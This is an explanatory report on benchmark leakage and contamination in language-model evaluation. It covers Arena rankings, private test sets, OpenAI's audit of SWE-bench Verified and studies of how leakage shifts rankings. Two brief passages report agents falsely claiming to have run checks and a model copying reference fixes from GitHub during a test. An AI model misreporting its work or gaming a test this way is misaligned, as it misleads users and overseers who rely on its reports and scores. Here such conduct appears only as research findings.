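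Li and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is observational. Longer answers may also be better, for example when a model shows its reasoning on a difficult problem, and the correction would then take away credit the model deserved. Separating the two effects would require varying length at random while keeping the content the same, and the team hoped to run such trials.

Arena has since used the same technique against other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted those votes. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. Such corrections work only for biases that somebody has noticed and can measure.

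### Web development, search and agents

Separate arenas cover work that a text conversation can't show. In the web development arena, part of LMArena's Code Arena, models build working websites and applications. LMArena launched Code Arena in November 2025, arguing that coding models no longer just produce a block of code in one go. Since February 2026 it has had separate rankings for single-page sites and larger applications with many files. Some entries name the harness as well as the model.

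The search arena compares answers from models that can search the web. Finding the answer is the task, so web access is not a leakage risk. When Arena added new models to this ranking in August 2025, it noticed that style affected votes differently than in ordinary chat, so it made the ranking without style control the default while it investigated.

*Computer Agent Arena* describes an academic platform for head-to-head voting on agents that operate a computer. Users compare the agents, which run anonymously in matching environments. The paper criticizes fixed benchmarks as narrow, prone to contamination and unlike real use.

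Arena's ranking of agents, which began in June 2026, doesn't use paired votes. Arena explains that users give an agent a real task, such as fixing a program or analysing accounts, and the site randomly chooses which model runs it. Each model should therefore receive a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so Arena can compare models' average results without giving two of them the same task. Users set 160,480 tasks in one week.

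The current index combines four measures listed on Arena's help pages: how often users confirm that a task is done, how often they praise the agent rather than complain, how well the agent responds to corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. A positive score means better than average.

These measures depend more on the operator's judgement than votes do. The original score for handling corrections gave no credit to a model that made no mistakes, because there was nothing to correct. Arena changed that in September 2026, and when it redefined the command-line measure in October, many models changed position. Users can also be wrong about whether a job is done. In a separate study of 90,000 sessions, Arena found agents claiming to have run checks that they had not run. A user who believed such a claim might well confirm the task as complete.

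### What Arena currently requires of developers

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules for getting a model into the rankings. The model must be generally available worldwide, through downloadable weights, a public API, or a public service such as a chatbot app. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, until the rating is stable. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score. The model must stay accessible for at least 30 days after launch, or Arena removes it.

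A developer can also have a score published shortly before the general release, if it meets these conditions:

- It offers the model on Arena for direct use when the score appears.
- It publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It keeps the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

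If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it is retested. The written confirmation gives Arena clear grounds for doing so, but Arena doesn't explain in the policy how it would discover a difference. A developer could also change a model after release without breaking this promise.

Developers may also test unreleased models under code names, and Arena gives them the results privately. If a developer later releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may test several variants before choosing one, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises as an advantage for a few large companies.

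Arena made small changes to its rules during 2026. The 30 April version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. It also listed new and leading models as ones Arena might show more often. The current version omits both provisions and adds that models must be "first-party foundation models".

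According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), Arena earns its money from paid evaluations, which were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer conversations from the test, with personal details removed, to help improve the model.

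## The case for keeping the test secret

Post-cutoff tests and arenas both need a steady supply of new questions. The owner of a private test set can keep using the same ones because web crawlers cannot collect unpublished questions. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, has used hidden questions from the start so that scores reflect general reasoning rather than familiarity with published tasks. This protection does not depend on the training cutoff a developer states, and it continues when newer models come out.

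Reusing questions makes scores comparable over time. If a developer has withdrawn an old model, a post-cutoff test can't compare it with a new one, but a secret test can, using the old model's earlier score. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, consists of small computer games whose rules the model has to work out. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on a hidden set of these games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Easier questions can't explain that rise, but a change of harness may explain some of it, because ARC Prize now also runs models in a harness that uses their developers' own tools for managing long conversations.

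However, secrecy doesn't prevent saturation. Five of the models that ARC Prize tested in October and November 2026 scored 98.5% on its oldest test, ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer rank them.

Supporters also argue that experts can write questions for the ability they want to measure, instead of relying on material from the web. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), who work at the language-services company RWS, describe a private test of 30 languages, including Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha. Professional linguists wrote sentences whose correctness depended on grammar English does not have, and models had to judge whether each sentence was correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36. It scored 0.94 on a sample of more ordinary errors, so a test made only of such errors would have missed the weakness.

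Writing questions to be hard can also bias a comparison. Burkert and colleagues kept sentences that had fooled at least two models on a fixed panel. Two of the panel's models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, then ranked near the bottom, as expected when the questions were chosen partly because they had fooled those models.

Newly written questions also avoid derivative contamination. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), software engineers wrote 100 original coding tasks, so no public project contains the reference fixes. The team keeps 76 of the tasks private and checked the set for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. Mathematicians also wrote original problems for FrontierMath, and most of those problems remain unpublished.

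### Copyleft licences and purchased code

Test owners differ in how much they hide and from whom. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divided 1,865 coding tasks from 41 projects into three parts. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models.

| Part | Tasks | Source | What the team published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
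| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither tasks nor scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

The tasks, reference fixes and tests come from each project's history, much as in SWE-rebench. Deng and colleagues left out fixes of only a few lines, and the average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files.

People do much more of the work than in SWE-rebench. They rewrite the problem description, list the solution's requirements, and name any functions that the tests will call. Engineers build each environment by hand, and reviewers remove tests that are irrelevant or too broad. When Deng and colleagues withheld the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions because they work differently from the reference fix.

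The public and held-out parts use only projects with copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License. Anyone may use and change such code, but whoever distributes a modified version has to release its source on the same terms. A company that sells a closed model might leave the code out of its training data because it worries that these terms could extend to the model. Deng and colleagues therefore think commercial developers are unlikely to have trained on the tasks.

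A copyleft licence is only a deterrent. It doesn't stop a crawler from downloading the code, and a developer who believes that training requires no licence has little reason to exclude it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the public part, acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models they tested, so the models may have memorised them. Copyleft also doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the test. In one of their runs, a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

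Private code bought from startups gives better protection against leakage because it was never on the public web. A crawler could not have collected it, and a model cannot look up the fix. The purchase agreements also prevent Scale AI from publishing the code, so outsiders can see the scores but not the tasks.

### ARC Prize's three levels

Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones.

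ARC Prize tests commercial models on its semi-private tasks and reserves its private tasks for a contest. Entrants submit their programs, which run without internet access, so the entrants never see the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

The leading commercial models can't be tested on ARC Prize's private set because their developers don't hand the models over. However well ARC Prize guards that set, anyone comparing these models has to rely on scores from the semi-private one.

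Most of ARC-AGI-3's tasks are hidden, unlike ARC-AGI-2's, which are mostly public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games only demonstrate the format, and ARC Prize excludes scores on them from its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves people had made.

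### Holding back part of a test

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in 2025, is mostly public. Specialists in many academic fields contributed very difficult questions with checkable answers. The organisers published 2,500 of them and held back others to check for overfitting. Published scores normally come from the public questions.

OpenAI published only 220 of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, also from 2025, and kept the rest private. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. There is no answer key to leak, but a developer who knew the tasks could still train a model on similar ones.

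### Using the gap between public and hidden scores

A test with both public and hidden questions can also reveal leakage. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen some of the answers, or its developer has tuned it to those questions.

Suppose a test owner writes 600 questions, publishes 400 chosen at random and hides the other 200. Model A scores 80% on the public questions and 62% on the hidden ones. Model B scores 71% and 69%. With this many questions, chance could easily produce B's two-point gap but would rarely produce one of more than about eight points, so A's 18-point gap needs another explanation. If A's ability is 62% and it gets every leaked question right, a leak of about 47% of the public questions and their answers would raise its public score to 80%. B is probably the better model because it scores higher on the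 hidden questions.

The random split between public and hidden questions matters because a difference in difficulty can look like leakage. A model that scores 80% on the public questions and 62% on the hidden ones may have seen the public ones in training, or the hidden ones may be 18 points harder. Easier hidden questions can also hide a leak, by raising the hidden score to match the inflated public one. Comparing the gaps of several models helps, since harder questions should lower all their scores, though not necessarily by the same amount for strong and weak models.

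ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets to be closely matched. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) observes that methods score remarkably similarly on the public and semi-private tasks. When ARC Prize verifies a submitted program, its policy is to accept the new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than three percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, ten on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

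The ARC-AGI-3 figures are much harder to interpret. According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The public games are easier according to the March 2026 paper, which would explain the gap, but harder according to ARC Prize's current policy, in which case the gap would suggest tuning. The 15-point limit doesn't help with scores this low, because a model that scored 13% on the public games and 0% on the hidden ones would still pass.

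SWE-bench Pro's published results have a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 9.1% of the commercial tasks. It solved 42.7% of the public tasks in the main runs and 17.6% in runs with a $2 cost limit, so the gap is about 34 or nine percentage points, depending on the settings. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of company codebases. For a fairer check, they held out 858 other tasks that resemble the public ones but come from different projects.

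A small gap can also be misleading. If A had also seen answers to 47% of the hidden questions, it would score 80% on both parts, and the gap would not reveal the leak. ARC Prize therefore tracks the gap over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

The gap also doesn't reveal training on the general type of question, because such training raises both scores. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and gives the example of training on large numbers of imitation games. Claude Opus 5 did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 test than earlier models, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games owned by one researcher, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. That result is consistent with training aimed at ARC-AGI-3's format, but Witness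 may also test somewhat different skills.

### Canary strings, encryption and other safeguards

Owners have several other ways to protect hidden questions, some of which also help with public ones. One is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that the owner puts in every file of a test. The string appears nowhere else, so a developer can search the training data for it and remove any file that contains it. If a model can produce the string, its training data almost certainly included a file from the test. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment security with a public dataset, asks anyone who finds its string in a model's output to report it. A model that can't produce the string may still have seen the questions, because people often copy questions into forums or blog posts without the string.

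A test's owner can keep crawlers from reading the questions by posting them as an encrypted file with the password beside it. A crawler gets only scrambled text, while a researcher can unlock the file in seconds. Burkert and colleagues cite *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, a 2023 paper by Jacovi and others, for this idea. Encryption prevents accidental collection of the questions but not deliberate training on them, and it fails once somebody reposts the unlocked questions.

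Repeated scores can reveal information about a test's questions even if nobody sees them. Suppose a contestant submits 20 versions of a program to a hidden test of 100 tasks. Each version can solve 50% of such tasks, and their errors are unrelated. The highest-scoring version will get about 59% by luck, so the contestant can gain nine points by keeping it, without having improved the program. Test owners therefore limit the number of submissions or the feedback. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed running scores on the semi-private tasks and used the private ones only once, after entries had closed. Leakage through scores was a greater concern in the earlier ARC-AGI-1 contests because, as ARC Prize acknowledged, their private set had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019.

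Semi-private tests also need agreements about how developers handle the data. Test questions reach the developer's servers as prompts, and any the developer stores may later end up in training data. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any of the data. It also switches off web search, because a model's search query could reveal part of a task to outsiders. The rules for *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, forbid running the private part on any service that can't give adequate guarantees about how the data will be stored or used.

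Such rules can leave a major model out of a comparison. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining the data. ARC Prize has since published results for Claude Fable 5.2. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Sealed computing, in which the hardware prevents either side from reading the other's data, would make hidden tests less dependent on promises.

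Finally, owners can replace questions that have reached many developers' servers. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year. Replacing questions limits the damage from a slow leak, but it also breaks continuity, which is one of the main reasons to keep a test secret. Owners can preserve some continuity by running a few models on both the old and new questions.

### What secrecy costs a small test owner

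Burkert and colleagues describe these trade-offs as a team with little power over the companies whose models it tests. They ask for terms that rule out storage or training wherever a company offers them, and otherwise send the questions under standard terms. Leaving out the models tested under standard terms would have protected the questions better but made the ranking less complete. The team also doesn't rotate its questions so, as the team acknowledges, exposure builds up with every round of testing.

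The test has one defence that doesn't depend on anyone's promise, which is that the models receive the sentences without the correct answers. Half of the sentences contain an error, and their order gives no clue to which ones. A developer who found them in its logs would need professional linguists to work out the answers. That makes accidental leakage much less harmful, though a determined developer could afford the linguists because there are only 100 sentences per language to mark.

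The main drawback is that other researchers can't rerun the test to check a score. To compensate, Burkert and colleagues publish their prompts, their procedures and 10 to 20 unused grammar examples per language. They argue that another team could follow the same method and build a comparable test. That would be a useful check on the method, but readers would still have to trust Burkert's team on any particular model's score, because the new sentences would differ in difficulty.

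Secrecy can also prevent researchers from openly publishing models' answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a test whose users must agree not to spread its questions. The researchers had stored no question text themselves, but when they scanned their records before release, they found 5,669 matches with it in 198 files, because the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning. They had to put the full records under the same access restrictions as the test and release only derived data openly.

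The owner of a secret test can still record how it produced each score. The rules for *GUIGuard-Bench* call for fixed versions of the questions, code, prompts and judging model for every private run. An auditor with access to the questions could repeat the run later, while everyone else sees only the overall results.

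## How much leakage changes the ranking of models

Recent questions, live votes and private test sets all take more work than reusing an old public test. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often leakage puts models in the wrong order. If leaked answers raise every model's score by about the same amount, the scores are too high, but a buyer who only wants to compare models can still rely on the ranking.

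### The case that rankings survive

The best precedent for this view comes from image recognition, where researchers long compared models on ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reviews studies that altered the photographs or switched to other image tests. Even small changes could lower the scores, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same.

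Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied this question for language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he thinks they are broken but can be fixed.

Rankings of language models are less stable, because each developer chooses its own training data. Hardt's group distinguishes leaked answers from "training on the test task", which means training a model on the kind of question a test contains, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from the test itself. The group considers this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but a model with more of this training can still outscore a better one.

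Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

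The team also trained only the older models on the practice material. These models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without that training, a lead similar to the one newer models had held. Training both groups further on the practice material removed the difference.

Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the newer models' original lead, because they should have helped whether or not the questions listed the answer options. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the software normally checks which answer a model gives the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear lead in that format. With the options listed, as in MMLU, they led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions.

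Zhang and colleagues extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. Tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they tested the models as released, the average tau was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. After they trained every model on each benchmark's practice questions, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

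The same team also ranked models by how well they predicted text that people wrote in 2025, which none could have memorised because all the models were older. The average agreement between these rankings and those from well-known benchmarks rose from 0.48 before the extra practice to 0.74 after it. This is the best evidence that public tests can still rank language models correctly.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the way organisers handled altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organisers let everyone do it. The makers of LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that gives every model the same preparation, argue that existing leaderboards mostly favour weaker models that were heavily prepared for the test over stronger ones that weren't.

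Equal preparation might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own. Under mild conditions, tuning every model equally before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

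However, a model that had memorised the test would probably keep its advantage even if every model got equal practice, because the practice questions are separate from the test questions. The two experimental papers compare different amounts of practice, but neither trains some models on the test answers to check whether equal practice removes their advantage.

The method also requires permission to train the models, which some commercial providers don't readily give. Zhang and colleagues used only models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no practice questions but still involves training each model. The ranking shows which model would be best after further training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model but less so to one that will use it as sold.

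### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known case against relying on an old public test concerns SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

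OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

In about 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In about 26 more, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the issue. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three faults in a mathematics library. The task description covers only one fault, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven or so had other defects.

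OpenAI had first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. This is temporal leakage, because the model used knowledge of a later version to solve a task set in an earlier one. The model may have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark.

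To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to try different approaches. One AI judge rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. When leakage was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model being questioned, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

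All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix from a short piece of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to an astronomy library and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix from the task's identifier alone.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the test in training, and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found some leakage there, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

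### What the audit implies about scores

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without leaked information and the other 418 tasks are all sound, a model without that information can't score above 83.6%. The top score was 80.9%. To reach that score without solving any faulty tasks, a model would have to solve about 97% of the sound ones.

The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points. If the top-scoring model had solved the same number of faulty tasks through leaked information, its score without them would have been 74.7%.

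These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The engineers described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. A model could sometimes guess a missing function name, so the true ceiling may be higher than 83.6%.
- OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. If o3 solved other faulty tasks from memory, the audit missed them, and the true ceiling is lower.
- The 31 tasks may not all be among the 82, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by reasoning or luck.

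The 6.2-point figure also doesn't measure how much leakage raised GPT-5.2's overall score. Recall may have helped with sound tasks too, which would make the total effect larger, but a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, and even with that number, readers couldn't tell how many of those tasks the model solved only because of leakage.

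Judging the ranking also requires knowing how many of the almost impossible tasks the other models solved, and OpenAI gives this count only for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 solved 31 and a rival solved 28, leakage would change the gap between them by only 0.6 points. If the rival solved 10, it would be at a disadvantage of 4.2 points. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores as a measure of programming skill, but it doesn't show that the models are in the wrong order. Models from three developers showed signs of recall, which fits the view that leakage raises all the leading scores.

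### What models can recall

A simple way to look for inflated scores is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, had more than 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several model families did systematically worse, while many leading models showed little sign of overfitting. Because the drops were uneven, GSM8K could have ranked an overfitted model too high.

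Models still differ widely in their exposure to GSM8K. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that, in the base-model experiment described earlier, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the test's problems with their answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) tested whether two Claude models could name the files that need changing to resolve issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the hardest version, the models saw only the issue text, without any code or file names. The paper compared the results with those on 500 issues from BeetleBox, a set drawn from other popular Python projects, and on recent issues from SWE-rebench.

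Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file in the reference fix for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified issues but only 12% of the BeetleBox issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures were 63% and 12%. The researchers conclude that the models had probably seen SWE-bench Verified in training.

That comparison exaggerates the gap if fixes in BeetleBox involve more files, because naming five files is harder than naming one. Even when a single correct file was enough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 73% of the SWE-bench Verified issues but only 43% of the BeetleBox ones. But when it was given a list of the project's files, it found at least one correct file for 84% of the SWE-bench Verified issues and 87% of the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025. Some of the advantage may therefore come from knowing the file layout of well-known projects rather than remembering the fixes.

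Prathifkumar and colleagues measured recall, not the share of issues the models could fix, so their results don't show how much leakage raised any score. The results also don't suggest that leakage changed the order of these two models, which scored within two points of each other on SWE-bench Verified when given only the issue.

### Scores on suspect and clean tasks

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how much leakage raises scores. It treats a task as suspect for a particular model if the project's code was probably in that model's training data and still contained the fix at the training cutoff.

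One method tests whether a project was in the training data by showing the model the beginning of a piece of code and checking whether it can supply a particular word that comes later. The word must be rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context. A second check, for the fix itself, is whether it appears in the last version of the project before the cutoff. On three open models whose training data is known, the method separated leaked from clean tasks well, wrongly flagging at most about 10% of the clean ones.

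The team then analysed 159 results that developers and researchers had submitted to two leaderboards by October 2025, 123 of them for SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the best submission for some of the models.

| Model | Solved among all 500 tasks | Solved among clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% (122 of 174) |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) |
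| Qwen3-Coder | 69.6% | 62.6% (109 of 174) |
| OpenAI o3 | 68.2% | 58.9% (83 of 141) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 26.4% (38 of 144) |
| Llama 3 | 41.2% | 27.3% (36 of 132) |

All the scores fall, but the order hardly changes. Wu and colleagues list 15 models, which make 105 possible pairs. Only one pair, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, swaps places, and those two started less than a point apart. The team concludes that benchmarks can still show genuine trends in performance despite leakage.

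Rankings change more on the other leaderboard, which covers the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. On clean tasks, o1 rises from fourth to second among 11 models, and Llama 4 falls from seventh to joint last. But the benchmark has only 128 Java tasks. Llama 4 solved four of the 58 that were clean for it, and the model that took seventh place solved six, so Llama 4's fall could easily be due to chance.

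BenchChecker's clean tasks may also be harder than the suspect ones. The first check found that every commercial model's training data included all the projects, so in practice a task counted as clean if its fix was no longer recognisable in the code by the cutoff. Programmers may be more likely to rewrite complicated code, in which case leakage would not fully explain the lower scores on clean tasks.

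A model may also have seen a "clean" fix in an older copy of the project, in a discussion of the issue or in the published benchmark. If many clean tasks had leaked, the two rankings could agree because leakage affected both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss older versions and doesn't cover discussions.

### What happens when researchers control the exposure

Comparing leaked and unleaked tasks is difficult because they may differ in other ways. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by controlling which answers a model sees. It uses 2,048 sets of small programming tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each task has four possible answers, and nothing in the task indicates which is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess.

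For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model. He trained one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so he could compare results on the same task with and without exposure to the answers.

| Model | Language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
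| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

Exposure raised accuracy in all four cases. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gains, which were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed the tables and fields. Paraphrasing a leaked test is therefore not enough to remove the effect of the leak.

Singh's results weaken the assumption that equal exposure has equal effects, although he did not set out to rank the models. After the same amount of exposure, Gemma led by almost eight points in SQL, and Mistral led by almost three in Python. Both models were guessing without the answers, so these leads reflect only what they retained from training. However, the settings that control how strongly the adapters act differed in all four cases and may account for some of the difference between the models.

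The sizes of these gains don't apply to ordinary benchmarks. Singh repeated each training example 32 times, late in training, whereas a benchmark may appear only once in a vast amount of training text. On real tasks, a model can also work out an answer it doesn't remember. Schaeffer and others (2026), whose experiment Singh summarises, used mathematics problems and found that the effect depends partly on how many copies of the test are in the training data.

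### When unequal exposure reverses an order

A weaker model overtakes a stronger one when leakage adds more to its score than the true gap between them. Suppose the stronger model can solve a share *s* of the test by ability and the weaker one a share *w*. A share *c* of the items leaked to the weaker model only. Of the leaked items that it would otherwise get wrong, it now gets a share *b* right. The order reverses if

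*b* × *c* × (1 − *w*) > *s* − *w*

The earlier example set *b* to 1 by assuming that the weaker model got every leaked item right. Gemma's score rose from 25.0% to 35.7% in the largest effect LeakScale reports, so exposure corrected about 14% of its wrong answers. The table shows how much of a test would have to leak to change the ranking in each case.

| True score of stronger model | True score of weaker model | Leak needed if *b* = 1 | Leak needed if *b* = 0.14 |
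|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 80% | more than 5% | more than 36% |
| 72% | 70% | more than 7% | more than 48% |
| 75% | 70% | more than 17% | impossible |
| 80% | 50% | more than 60% | impossible |

Leakage usually leaves large gaps between models intact but may often erase gaps of one or two points. In BenchChecker's results, Doubao-Seed leads Claude 4 by two points on SWE-bench Verified, or ten tasks. If leakage alone let one model solve ten more tasks than another, it would create or erase a lead of that size. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible, so a difference of ten between models is plausible, though the audit doesn't show that one exists.

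Among the four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, exposure to leaked test items differed enough to put a five-point lead in doubt. ERNIE averaged 85.2, ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base with 80.0 and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base with 79.9. Marking all leaked items as wrong lowers ERNIE's average by 16.6 points, MiMo's by 5.0 and Hy3's by 1.3. If each model could have solved the same share of its leaked items unaided, ERNIE stays first when that share is above about 65% and falls to last only when it is below about 52%. Many of these items come from easy tests on which good models score well above 65%, so ERNIE might deserve its lead. But the paper counted only exact matches, and any leaks it missed would make that less likely.

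Exposure can also differ between two versions of a model. The same researchers looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro and the older Kimi K3 had been exposed to the hidden marking rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Possible hidden rules appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on nine of 63 tasks and in Kimi K3's work on one. An AI judge identified these cases, so some may be mistaken. If the difference is real, the benchmark may overstate how much the new version improved.

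Testers could measure how much leakage changes the ranking of models on a given test by randomly splitting its questions into public and hidden halves, as described earlier for detecting leaks. They would publish one half with answers, wait for developers to release models with training cutoffs after publication, and run all the models on both halves in the same harness. They could then compare how much better each model scores on the public half.

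Models with cutoffs before publication should do equally well on both halves, so their scores would check the method. If the newer models all gained about the same on the public half, Hardt's more optimistic view of public tests would hold for that test. If one model led a rival by three points on the public half but had gained five points more there than the rival, the public ranking would be wrong. The test would need many tasks, because chance affects all four scores, two for each model.

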